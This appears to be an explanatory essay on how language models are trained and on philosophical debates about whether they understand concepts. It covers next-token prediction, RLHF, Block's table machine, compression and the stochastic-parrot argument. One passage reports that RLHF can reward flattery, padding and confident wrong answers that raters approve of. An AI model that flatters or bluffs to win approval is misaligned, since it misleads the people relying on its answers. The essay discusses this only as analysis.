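# Do language models understand what they write, or only predict the next word? Understanding, concepts and "bullshit" in machine text

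## How a language model produces text, and the two questions it raises

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which small piece of text comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models and write fluently about things they have never experienced, such as the taste of coffee. Philosophers, linguists and AI researchers disagree about two questions. The first is whether a model understands the concepts its sentences express. The second is whether critics are right to call its text "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Both answers depend on details of how the models work.

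### From text to numbers

Before a model can process a sentence, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The cuts depend on which strings of letters are common in text, so the pieces need not match a word's grammatical parts. Each token has a number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and some current models have more than 200,000 (Pietsch, 2026, *Words as Difference Makers*).

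The model then replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. The list has 1,600 numbers in the largest GPT-2 and 12,288 in the largest version of its successor, GPT-3. The numbers start out random. As training adjusts them, tokens that occur among similar neighbours end up with similar vectors, as with "purchase" and "buy", which are interchangeable in most sentences.

The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 48 in the largest GPT-2 and 96 in the largest GPT-3. In each layer, a step called attention moves information between positions in the text. For every token, it computes a score against each earlier token, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and blends in information from the earlier tokens in those proportions. A second step transforms each vector separately. The vector for "bat" might at first carry features of both the animal and the sports equipment.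 Keller and Eisenmann explain that if "baseball" came earlier in the text, the animal features may drop out in later layers.

The model uses two kinds of numbers. The weights transform vectors as they pass through the layers. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, which stay fixed once training ends. The vectors are the model's internal activity, and they change with every new token. Engineers can record all of this activity, but working out what it means is much harder, because an automatic procedure set the weights and no designer chose what any one of them is for.

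### Predicting the next token

After the last layer, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is" and, for simplicity, the vocabulary has only four tokens. In this invented example, a trained model might give "Paris" a probability of 80%, "a" 10% (as in "a city on the Seine"), "located" 6% and "Lyon" 4%.

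An untrained model starts close to even odds, here 25% for each token. In training, the model receives a real passage, predicts each next token from the ones before it, and gets a penalty called the loss:

loss = −log p

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the passage continues with "Paris", the loss at 25% is 1.39, using natural logarithms. It falls to 0.69 once "Paris" has a probability of 50%, to 0.22 at 80% and to 0.01 at 99%. Confident mistakes cost a lot: at a probability of 1% the loss would be 4.61. A procedure called gradient descent works out, for every weight, which direction of change would lower the loss, and moves all the weights a tiny step that way. The loss for a whole passage is the sum of the losses for its tokens. Repeating this over a very large body of text is the first stage of training, pretraining, and it needs no human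 labelling, since the text itself supplies the right answers.

Counting past word sequences is not enough to predict the next word. Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, searched Google for "tickled an echidna" and found no page containing the phrase. A program that only counted past sequences would give "echidna" no chance of following "tickled an". A language model can still give it some chance, based on sentences about other animals.

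The training loss depends on how well the model predicts the text, whether or not the text is true. If a training page reads "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the loss on that page falls as the model assigns more probability to "Sydney", even though the capital is Canberra. Pretraining therefore favours true continuations only to the extent that writers get the facts right, which they usually do for capital cities.

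To produce a sentence, the system draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until it draws a token that marks the end. A setting called temperature, T, adjusts the odds of each draw. If zᵢ is the model's score for token i, then

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

so that a low temperature sharpens the differences between tokens and a high one flattens them. In the invented example:

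| Next token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 97.7% | 80% | 54.0% |
| a | 1.5% | 10% | 19.1% |
| located | 0.5% | 6% | 14.8% |
| Lyon | 0.2% | 4% | 12.1% |

Developers could have the system always choose the most probable token, but Pietsch notes that this makes the text less varied and less like human writing. The bottom row shows the drawback of variety. At a temperature of 1, about one run in twenty-five continues with "Lyon", even though the model gives "Paris" twenty times the probability, and every later prediction in that run is then based on text that includes "Lyon". In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) warns against confusing the distribution a model has learned with a single sample from it. This is a reason to distrust any argument about understanding or honesty that rests on a single transcript, whether embarrassing or impressive.

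### Post-training: ratings and checks

A model that has only been pretrained, called a base model, makes a poor assistant. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that a base model given a quiz question may continue with another, such as "What is the capital of Italy?", because quiz questions usually come in lists. Post-training turns the base model into one that answers questions. Developers usually train it first on examples of instructions and good replies, then have it produce its own answers and reward the better ones.

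The older way to decide which answers are better is to ask people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, raters see two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. Comparing pairs works better than marking answers out of ten because, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes, the same person may give the same answer different marks on different days. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the raters' choices by giving each answer a score. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 3 and 1 give the same prediction as 7 and 5. Training then adjusts the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable.

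RLHF directly rewards answers that raters approve of. Raters who know the subject will mostly approve of true answers, but those who can't spot an error may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. Flattery and padding can also raise the score an answer gets from the reward model. Lin stresses that RLHF changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills.

The newer method replaces the rater with a program that checks whether the model's answer to a mathematics problem matches the known solution, or whether its code passes tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model this way, rewarding correct answers and proper formatting, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the dominant approach for building reasoning models. Microsoft AI (2026) describes many thousands of steps of such reinforcement learning for its reasoning model,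 MAI-Thinking-1. Essays and advice have no answer key, so developers can write a list of criteria and have another language model grade each answer against it. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) acknowledges that the quality of the grading then limits the quality of the training.

A reasoning model writes a long run of tokens, often hidden from the user, before it gives its answer. It produces them by next-token prediction, as it does all its text. Later predictions can build on these intermediate steps because they become part of the text, much as a person can use a half-finished sum on paper.

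Researchers disagree about how much this training adds. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) cites 2025 experiments in which Yue and colleagues let models try each problem many times. Models trained with automatic checks often did better than their base models on the first attempt, but with many attempts the base models solved as many problems or more. This suggests that the training mainly makes a model more likely to give correct answers that the base model could already reach occasionally. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes the same training as teaching new capabilities, and experiments on 2025 models cannot settle the question for models of late 2026. Either way, someone who asks a question once will notice a large improvement.

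Tools change what the system can do without changing how the model predicts. The software around the model treats certain outputs as commands, runs a search or calculation, and adds the result to the text before the next prediction. Lin gives an early example, GeneGPT, which connected a language model to databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information. It scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. A correct answer from a current chatbot may therefore draw on the model's weights, the conversation so far or a page the system has just fetched.

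### What current models can do

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability by its "time horizon". *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines this as the time a human needs for software tasks that the model completes with 50% probability. In early 2026, the longest horizon rose from about five hours to about twelve with the release of two models two and a half months apart, though *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for the second figure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that by November, after METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks, the best models could finish work that takes a person about a week. That same month, Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and *Lean verification of the Riemann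 Hypothesis* (Lean community, 2026) certifies the proof as correct.

Models do worse when no program can check the answer. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Success on tasks a program can check is therefore a poor guide to success on other tasks, and the answer to whether models understand may have to differ by subject.

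### Understanding and concern for truth

Suppose a child asks four people why most coasts have two high tides a day. The first is an oceanographer who wants the child to get it right. She explains that the Moon pulls harder on the near side of the Earth than on the far side, so the water rises on both, and she corrects a mistake she makes along the way. The second is an oceanographer who lectures on a cruise ship. He knows the subject just as well, but he wants to please his audience and tells them whatever they will enjoy hearing, true or false. The third is a grandfather who knows part of the explanation. He says in good faith that the Moon pulls the water towards it, and when the child asks about the far side of the Earth, he admits that he can't explain it and goes to look it up. The fourth is a dinner guest who once heard the phrase "gravitational gradient". He uses it confidently, without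 knowing or caring whether what he says is correct.

The careful oceanographer understands tides and cares about the truth. The lecturer, also an oceanographer, has only the understanding, the grandfather has only the concern for truth, and the guest has neither. All four could say the same true sentence, so a listener can't tell from the sentence alone whether the speaker understands tides or cares about the truth.

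Each question needs a different test. To test understanding, we can change the problem, for example by asking what would happen to the tides if the Moon vanished. Someone who understands the explanation can work out that the Sun would still raise smaller tides. To test concern for truth, we can look for a case where the true answer is unwelcome and see whether the speaker changes their story to suit the audience. The lecturer would pass the first test and fail the second, and the grandfather would do the reverse. A good record of accuracy doesn't settle either question, because even a printed tide table is right nearly every day without understanding the sea or caring about the truth.

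This is harder to apply to a language model than to the four speakers, who are people with beliefs and aims. Lin grants that models have functional understanding, the ability to use information appropriately across tasks, but denies that they have unified beliefs or intentions. Keller and Eisenmann are more open to machine cognition and reject the argument that a training objective as simple as prediction rules it out. If Lin is right, a model cannot bluff in quite the way the dinner guest does, because the guest wants to impress someone. One could still ask whether the model's statements depend on what its internal activity marks as true or on what earned approval in training.

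## What it means to understand something or to have a concept

In the tides example, a question about the Moon vanishing distinguished the oceanographers from the dinner guest. Philosophers disagree about why such questions test understanding. On one view, understanding tides is just the ability to answer them. On another, a good answer is only evidence of something inside the speaker, such as a mental model of how the Moon, the Sun and the sea affect one another. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), call these the ability-based and model-based accounts. They use the two accounts to organise the many things researchers mean when they say a machine understands, and endorse neither.

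Nobody can check a claim that a system understands something until the speaker specifies both the system and the target, meaning what it is supposed to understand. In "ChatGPT understands English", the system could be the general design that all language models share, one trained model with fixed weights, that model with a search tool, or the model together with a person who prompts it step by step. The answer may differ between them. GeneGPT scored well on genomics questions because it could consult a database, so the credit belongs to the model and the database together. The target is also ambiguous, since "English" could mean its grammar, the meanings of its words or the ability to recognise sarcasm.

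### LOOK-UP and EQUATION

Chen and colleagues compare two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP stores a table of observed distances. EQUATION calculates

d = 0.5 × g × t²

where d is the distance, t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the Earth's surface. The formula gives 4.9 metres after one second and 19.6 metres after two. On the same test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%. EQUATION loses marks because its formula ignores air resistance, which affected the real objects in the table.

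An ability-based account of understanding can count answers to new questions as well as scores on familiar ones, where LOOK-UP does better. Suppose the table covers only whole seconds and someone asks how far an object falls in 2.5 seconds. LOOK-UP has no entry for that time, while EQUATION gives 30.6 metres. Counting such cases therefore favours EQUATION. A model-based account also favours EQUATION, because the formula contains the relationship between time and distance, in which doubling the time quadruples the distance. The table contains only pairs of numbers that fit that relationship.

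Each account has a weakness. A person's brain might encode Newton's law of gravitation while the person constantly misapplied it, and most of us would hesitate to say they understood gravity. A model-based account therefore has to require that the internal model guides behaviour. An ability-based account has to specify how far an ability extends. EQUATION does well with a steel ball and badly with a feather, so perhaps it understands only falls in which air resistance hardly matters. Any finite set of tests leaves some doubt about untested cases.

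The account of understanding we choose also affects what a good test score can prove. When a law student passes the bar exam, we take the result as evidence of wider legal skills, because people who pass usually have those skills, but this may not be true of a machine. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, describe a test in which a model reads an argument and picks the statement that fits it. One argument was that felons should be allowed to vote, because a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The choices were "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". BERT, an early language model from Google, scored almost as well as people. Researchers then noticed that words such as "not" helped to predict the correct choice. When they altered the test to remove this clue, BERT did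 little better than guessing.

### Block's table machine

LOOK-UP fails when a question falls outside its table. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a table large enough to cover every question. He used it to argue against the idea that intelligence depends only on what a system does or would do. Block's machine stores every possible one-hour conversation in which one of the two parties responds sensibly throughout. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with that remark and types the reply that comes next. After the judge's second remark, it looks for a conversation that starts with all three lines so far, and so on until the hour is up.

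Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence, even though it would answer any question as sensibly as a person. This is a much harder case for the ability-based account than LOOK-UP, because asking a new question cannot reveal that the machine is only looking up answers. If the judge asks what would happen to the tides without the Moon, the table already contains a good answer. John Searle's better-known Chinese room, in which a man answers messages by following a rulebook, also challenges the ability-based account.

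In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami replied that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. Anyone could find at least one difference in behaviour, since the machine produces no reply in the sixty-first minute. Block could meet that point by making the table longer.

Another reply is that nobody could build the machine. If a conversation had only 100 steps with ten sensible choices at each, the table would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real system that copes with a wide range of new questions must therefore be doing something other than looking up whole conversations, which is a good reason to treat behaviour as strong evidence of understanding in practice. But this reply doesn't defend the claim that understanding consists in behaviour, because Block's objection requires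 only that it be possible for two systems to behave alike while only one understands.

### Does a system's history matter?

Some philosophers add a condition to both accounts: a system must have acquired its model or ability in the right way. Chen and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels photographs of strawberries "class 949". On this view, the number, which has no connection to fruit in itself, is about strawberries because the training photographs with that label showed strawberries and the people who sorted them had strawberries in mind. Names may work similarly. People today can refer to Napoleon because their use of the name goes back, through other speakers, to people who knew him.

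In a second example, an AI therapist gets to know a patient called Alex over many sessions. Another person called Alex, whom the system has never dealt with, is so similar that sessions with her would have left it in exactly the same state. Many people would say that the system understands only the first Alex. If so, the difference lies in the system's history, because nothing else about the system distinguishes the two.

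The objection is that a system's history adds nothing to what it can do now. Suppose a random-number generator produced the exact weights of a trained model by chance. The copy would answer every question just as the original does, yet anyone who insists on the right history would have to say that it understands nothing. A good history is not enough either. LOOK-UP's entries could come from careful measurements of real objects, and saying that it understood gravity would still give it too much credit.

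A system's history seems to matter more for what its words are about than for how well it grasps the subject. History can also affect performance. Training on other models' text can improve a model, but repeated training on machine output can ruin it, because its output gradually drifts away from the original data.

### Does understanding require consciousness?

A second optional condition is subjective experience. Chen and colleagues quote the philosopher Stephen Turner on a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. The daughter can use the word correctly but lacks the experience. Some philosophers make a similar point about imagination. A person may know that the Sun is 1.3 million times the size of the Earth and still gain something from seeing the two represented by a bowling ball and a peppercorn. If picturing the difference deepens understanding,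 a being that cannot consciously picture anything may lack that kind of understanding.

There are three main arguments against the view that understanding requires experience. First, people often feel that they understand something when they don't, so the feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether they do. This counts against requiring that feeling, but not against requiring the experience of love in order to understand love. Second, experience may be needed only to build the right mental model. Perhaps nobody can form a good model of love without having loved, but the understanding would still lie in the model, and a machine that somehow acquired the same model would have it too. Third, researchers have no agreed way to measure experience. This makes the requirement hard to apply to machines, but it doesn't show that the requirement is wrong.

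Whether understanding requires consciousness depends largely on what is being understood. It is hard to see what a feeling would add to EQUATION's grasp of falling objects. A system might also predict that a bereaved person will sleep badly and dread anniversaries, and so understand a good deal about the effects of grief, without knowing what grief feels like. Consciousness is plausibly necessary for understanding the feeling itself. There is much less reason to think it necessary for understanding tides, tax law or prime numbers, which a machine without experiences could in principle understand.

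### What a concept is

To think that birds fly, a person needs the concept of a bird and the concept of flying. Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Concepts*, call concepts the building blocks of thoughts, which people rely on to sort things into categories, draw inferences, learn and make decisions. Theories of concepts disagree about what having one involves:

| Theory | What it takes to have the concept of a bird | What a machine would need |
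|---|---|---|
| Definition | Grasping conditions that all birds and only birds meet | To apply every condition correctly to unfamiliar animals |
| Prototype | Comparing animals with a typical bird | Graded judgements, with robins nearer the centre than penguins |
| Role in a theory or in inference | Connecting birds with eggs, wings, nests and flight in one's reasoning | To draw the right conclusions, for example that a bird with clipped wings is still a bird |
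| Link to the world | Having the right causal connection to actual birds | Contact with birds, perhaps by way of people who have seen them |

The definition theory, the strictest, defines a concept by conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Classical Theory of Concepts*). This suits "even number" well, but most people would struggle to define "bird" or "game" that way. Prototype theory explains why people are quicker to agree that a robin is a bird than that a goose is. But *Why concepts are (probably) vectors* (Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues, 2024) points out that people also treat some even numbers as more typical than others. No even number is more even than another, so a typicality effect can't by itself prove that a concept is a prototype.

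Piantadosi and colleagues use fractions to explain how a concept could get its meaning from its role. A computer can store a fraction as a pair of whole numbers, (a, b), and add two fractions by the rule

(a, b) + (c, d) = (ad + cb, bd)

so that a half plus a third is (1, 2) + (1, 3) = (5, 6), or five sixths. Nothing in the pair itself marks the first number as the numerator. It counts as the numerator because of what the rules do with it. Similarly, much of what people know about postage stamps consists of connections with letters, payment and delivery. A machine could have a concept in this sense if its internal states were connected in the right ways, whether or not it had ever handled a stamp.

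Theories of the fourth kind deny that internal connections are enough. Rey (1998), in *Concepts*, gives the example of water, a concept people arguably have because they interact with H₂O and defer to experts about what it is. Two-factor theories combine an internal part, which explains how people reason, with an external part, which determines what the concept applies to. On such a theory, a language model could have the internal part but lack the external one.

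Piantadosi and colleagues argue that lists of numbers like the ones inside language models could, in principle, do most of what these theories ask. Distances between vectors can reflect typicality, so that "robin" lies closer to "bird" than "penguin" does. Directions can reflect relations. For example, taking the vector for "cars", subtracting "car" and adding "apple" gives roughly "apples". Their argument is about the format in which a mind could store concepts, and it doesn't establish that any existing model has the same concepts as people. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, suggested that one concept may be linked to several kinds of structure at once. If they are right, a machine could have part of what makes up a human concept, and it would be misleading to answer just yes or no when asked whether it has that concept.

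### The generality constraint

The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a condition that applies across all these theories. He argued in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that a thinker who can think that a is F must also be able to think that a is G, for any property G of which the thinker has a concept. For example, someone who can think that the kettle is hot and that the cup is cracked must also be able to think that the kettle is cracked and that the cup is hot. Evans allowed exceptions for combinations that make no sense, such as a prime number being thirsty. In *Concepts*, Shea (2024) expresses a related idea by calling concepts recombinable elements of thought.

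A parrot that says "the kettle is hot" whenever it hears water boil doesn't meet Evans's constraint, because it cannot take the phrase apart and use "hot" for anything else. Swapping words is not enough either, since a few lines of code could print every combination of four nouns and four adjectives. To show that a machine has the concepts, we would have to check that it can use each new combination, for example by concluding that a cracked kettle may leak and that someone should pick up a hot cup carefully. A machine might do this reliably in some subjects and fail in others. Because the constraint is all or nothing, such a machine would not strictly have the concepts, although it would come much closer than the parrot.

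### Compression

EQUATION is not only more general than LOOK-UP but also shorter, and several researchers think that this is no accident. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, uses a standard way of comparing a hypothesis with a plain list of the data. A hypothesis, or model, M compresses a set of data D if

L(M) + L(D | M) < L(D)

where L(D) is the number of bits needed to list the data, L(M) is the number needed to state the model, and L(D | M) is the number needed to record whatever the model gets wrong. Suppose, to invent some figures, that a table holds 1,000 measured distances at 20 bits each, or 20,000 bits. If the formula takes 500 bits and correcting each of its predictions takes another 5, the total is 5,500. With 2,000 measurements the table grows to 40,000 bits, while the formula and its corrections need only 10,500. For Freeborn, pure memorisation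 is the extreme case in which a system's internal description grows with the amount of data, and such a system has no understanding of the subject. This would rule out Block's machine as well as LOOK-UP.

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin declared that "comprehension is compression". Queloz and Beckmann (2026) reject this in *Why We Care About Understanding*, using an example from astronomy. Johannes Kepler reduced Tycho Brahe's records of the planets to three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened the records by rewriting them in shorthand, but nobody would have learned anything about planets from the result, because shorthand exploits patterns in how Brahe wrote rather than in how planets move. On their account, to understand something is to have a mental model of how its parts are related. Compression is a by-product of understanding, because such a model makes good predictions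 and whatever can be predicted need not be stored separately.

Freeborn also denies that compression is enough for understanding. An image classifier may compress its training data by relying on the background of each photograph, and then fail when the background changes. The two papers differ mainly in emphasis. Freeborn uses compression to help define understanding, while Queloz and Beckmann start from the mental model and treat compression as its effect.

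### Fractured or polyphonic?

Mitchell and Krakauer report a 2022 survey that asked researchers who work on language and computers whether they agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, "understand natural language in some nontrivial sense". Of the 480 who responded, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. The statement doesn't define "nontrivial", so some of the split may be over what counts as understanding rather than what machines could do.

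Mitchell and Krakauer tie human understanding to concepts, which they treat as compact models of cause and effect. People use these models to generalise from few examples, reason about what might have been and explain things to others. In early 2023 Mitchell and Krakauer wrote that language models largely lacked these abilities. That assessment is out of date for mathematics at least, where Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Their suggestion that very large systems of statistical correlations might amount to a new, nonhuman form of understanding has held up better.

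Freeborn's view of neural networks lies between the two camps in the survey. For Freeborn, a system understands a property of something if it contains an adequate model of the thing, the model tracks the property without memorising it, stable links connect the parts of the model to the parts of the thing, and the system can use the model to work out facts about the property. These conditions require neither consciousness nor language. Freeborn argues that neural networks often meet them, but in a patchy way that he calls "fractured understanding". A network tends to acquire many regularities that each hold in a limited area, rather than the few universal principles a scientist would look for. Training finds patchwork solutions more easily, and it rewards low error however the network achieves it.

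Freeborn illustrates this with two networks trained on Brahe's observations of Mars. The first learned to predict a position in the sky directly from a date. It reproduced the recorded positions and filled in the gaps between them, but it had no representation of an orbit. The second had the geometry of an elliptical orbit built in and only had to find the right settings. It estimated the period at 687.05 days (the modern figure is about 687) and the eccentricity, which measures how far the orbit departs from a circle, at 0.096 (the modern figure is 0.093). Freeborn acknowledges that the designers had supplied much of Kepler's insight. The example shows how much a network's understanding can depend on what its designers build in, but it is little evidence of how often large networks find such structure unaided. Freeborn also sets language models aside as a harder case, because one has to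 ask first whether the model understands language and then whether this gives it an understanding of the world.

In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Queloz and Beckmann, who earlier divided machine understanding into three tiers, agree with Freeborn that many separate mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to a language model's answers. But they object to the word "fractured" because it suggests that something whole has broken. They prefer "polyphonic", a term for music with several independent voices. Having many mechanisms can be an advantage. When researchers disabled a part of GPT-2 that helps it supply the right name in a sentence, other parts took over.

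Queloz and Beckmann say that a model understands what it is doing in a given case if its answer comes from "sound circuitry", meaning internal mechanisms that reflect the relevant structure of the subject, are correctly activated by the case, and control the answer. Their definition separates how deep a model's understanding is from how much it influences what the model writes. They cite experiments in which one mechanism correctly judged whether an argument was logically valid, but was outweighed by others that responded to whether its content was plausible. The model had some understanding of validity, but this had too little influence to stop it from tending to reject valid arguments about absurd things. A right answer can also make a model seem to understand more than it does. A version of GPT-2 that classified film reviews accurately relied on the names of actors, and changing a name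 often reversed its classification.

Some researchers would prefer to drop the word "understanding" and talk only about reliability. Queloz and Beckmann reply with the case of a doctor who asks a model about a puzzling patient. The model may have scored 95% on a medical test, but the doctor needs to know how it does on cases like this one. She can't tell which cases those are without knowing what disease the patient has, which is what she is trying to find out. She therefore needs to know whether the model's answer depends on the causes and symptoms of the disease or on superficial cues, which is close to asking whether the model understands it. This is a good reason to keep the question, although a doctor cannot inspect a model's circuitry during a consultation to answer it.

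The remaining disagreement is about what standard machines should meet. Freeborn compares networks with an ideal of scientific understanding, in which a few explicit principles explain many things. He accepts that people often fall short of it too, for example when they catch a ball without being able to describe its path. In their paper on compression, Queloz and Beckmann trace our taste for simple principles partly to social needs. Experts have to show others that they can be trusted, and teachers have to pass on what they know in a limited time. A system trained only to predict accurately doesn't have to do either, so it could develop what they call opaque understanding, which predicts well but is too complicated for anyone to read. On this view, a machine may understand something without having simple principles, but a collapse in its performance on new cases, like BERT's when the word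 "not" was no longer a useful cue, is still evidence against understanding.

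## Whether predicting the next word rules out understanding

Some critics think nobody needs to test a language model to find out whether it understands, because the way developers train it already gives the answer. Their argument has three premises:

1. Developers train language models only to predict the next token.
2. A system that learns only to predict the next token learns only the statistics of text.
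3. Having the statistics of text is not understanding.

If all three are true, a model understands nothing, however good its answers are. David Leslie, who studies the ethics of AI, made a blunt version of this argument in 2023. Keller and Eisenmann quote his view that models "stitch together vectorized symbol strings based on the probabilities of their co-occurrence" and so lack a basic capacity for semantics, the side of language that concerns meaning.

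The critics' best-known slogan comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and a parrot can say "Polly wants a cracker" without knowing what the sentence means. Lin points out that the paper was a broad critique of the size of the models, the origins of their data and the harms of machine text that reads as human. The claim that models stitch together linguistic forms without reference to meaning was only one part of it. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber explain in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) that this claim also differs from the claim that models only predict the next word. Parrots copy sounds without predicting anything, while a system that predicts words might in principle use their meanings to do so. Anyone who calls a model a parrot because it predicts words still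 has to show that prediction excludes meaning.

### What post-training changes

The premise that language models are trained only to predict the next word was true of GPT-3 when OpenAI released it in 2020, but it isn't true of the chatbots people use now. Post-training rewards a model for answers that raters prefer or that pass an automatic check, and this changes what its probabilities mean. After pretraining, a probability of 80% for "Paris" is a forecast of what a writer would put next. After reinforcement learning, it also reflects which answers earned a reward. The model still produces one token at a time, so "next-token predictor" describes the mechanism well enough, but it leaves out part of what the model was trained to do.

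Grzankowski and colleagues make this point with two household products. Play-Doh was first sold as a wallpaper cleaner. It became a toy after children began to play with it and the manufacturer added colours and moulds to make it better for play. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but its makers designed it to displace water from machine parts and don't seem to have reworked the basic product for lubrication, so it is still a water displacer. On this view, a thing gets a new function when its makers start improving it for a new use. Language models have therefore gained a new function, as Play-Doh did, because developers have improved them at answering questions and giving advice. This is a reasonable account of what models are for, but it doesn't establish whether they understand anything, because a manufacturer can adapt a product to a new job without giving it any understanding. Grzankowski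 and colleagues leave the question of meaning open.

A critic can reply that post-training only brings out what pretraining put in. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) defends this view, based on a result in which further training on just 1,000 examples brought a model's reasoning up to the level of o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. A thousand examples seem too few to teach reasoning from nothing, so the ability must have come from the proofs, code and arguments in the pretraining text. Researchers dispute this, but if it is right, predicting text must have taught the model much more than which words tend to occur together.

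### What a predictor can learn

A training goal doesn't describe what a system learns in order to reach it. Keller and Eisenmann compare training with natural selection, which favours only survival and reproduction but has produced animals that defend territories and form social bonds. Training that rewards only good predictions could likewise produce any internal process that improves them. The comparison shows that a simple goal can lead to complex means, but not that language models have developed such means, since natural selection also produced bacteria, which survive and reproduce without thinking.

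The word "statistics" also has two senses here. In the narrow sense, the statistics of a text are counts of how often each sequence of words occurs. In the broad sense, they include every regularity that helps to predict the text, and some of those come from whatever the text is about. Records of high tides, for example, are statistics, but the best way to predict them is to model the Moon and the Sun. It is easy to agree that a system with only counts doesn't understand. The claim that a predictor learns only statistics is also easy to accept in the broad sense, which rules out very little. But the argument works only if both premises use the word in the same sense, so the critic has to show that models learn nothing beyond counts or something equally shallow.

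The mathematician Claude Shannon generated text from counts in 1948. Williamson describes his method. Shannon opened a book at random, read until he came to the last word he had written, and copied down the word after it. He then repeated this with another page. One sample begins "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER", which sounds like English for a few words at a time and is about nothing. Counting longer sequences gives better text, but the counts soon run out. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible contexts of 20 tokens is

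50,000²⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁹³

or more than a trillion for every atom in the observable universe. Google trained PaLM 2, a model from 2023, on 3.6 trillion tokens, according to Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. Each position in that text supplies at most one context of 20 tokens, so a table of counts would have at most 3.6 × 10¹² entries. Most of the possible contexts are gibberish, but leaving them out doesn't rescue the table. If only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would still be 10²⁰ contexts, and the training text would cover at most one in 28 million. Twenty tokens is roughly one sentence, and chatbots handle conversations thousands of tokens long.

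A model must therefore generalise from contexts in its training text to contexts that never occurred there. It can still memorise a good deal. Millière and Buckner note that neural networks can memorise millions of arbitrary labels and that models sometimes reproduce long passages of their training text. They propose treating Block's table machine as the default explanation of a model's success until the evidence rules it out. They conclude that models can also blend patterns flexibly into new text. But a model could do some of this by, for example, treating "purchase" and "buy" alike, without grasping what happens in a sale.

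Predicting the next word can require following a whole plot. Suppose the last page of a detective story reads "The murderer, said the inspector, was", and the next word is the culprit's name. Counts of word sequences don't help, because no other book has the same set of characters and clues. But a reader who has kept track of the alibis and motives can predict the name with some confidence. Williamson gives a similar example from a geometry textbook, in which a symbol is missing from a proof. The symbol clearly stands for a point, but a reader can't tell which one from the paragraph alone. Someone who knows geometry and has read the previous page can be almost certain. Williamson concludes that a system that is very good at predicting the next token must have some sort of understanding.

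The conclusion depends heavily on "very good". A model might name the murderer because its training text included reviews that gave away the ending, or because the least suspicious character is often guilty. Training also does little to reward solving this particular case. Suppose the book has six suspects and 100,000 tokens. Giving each suspect equal probability produces a loss of 1.79 on the name, and 99% confidence in the right one produces a loss of 0.01. Solving the murder therefore lowers the average loss per token by about 0.00002. The benefit becomes large only if the same skill helps to predict many tokens in other texts. The general ability to follow an argument is likely to help that much, but a kind of inference that writers seldom need is less likely to. Training on prediction can therefore reward understanding, but we have to examine a particular model to find out whether it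 has acquired any.

### Describing a system at a low level

Millière and Buckner use the term "Redescription Fallacy" for denying that a system has a capacity merely because its workings can be described in simpler terms. One example is the argument that a model can't understand because everything inside it, however elaborate, is only calculation with statistics. A piano is a collection of hammers that strike strings, but it can produce harmony, and a brain made of firing neurons can think. Anyone making this argument about models would also need evidence that next-token prediction or linear algebra cannot produce understanding, however it is organised.

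The reply removes a bad reason for denying that models understand, but it doesn't show that they do. A pocket calculator can be described as a collection of switches, and that description leaves out no understanding because the calculator has none. Millière and Buckner accept this point. They argue that facts about a model's design, size, data and training goal are often not enough to determine what it can do, and that researchers need to run experiments on both the behaviour and the inner workings of trained models.

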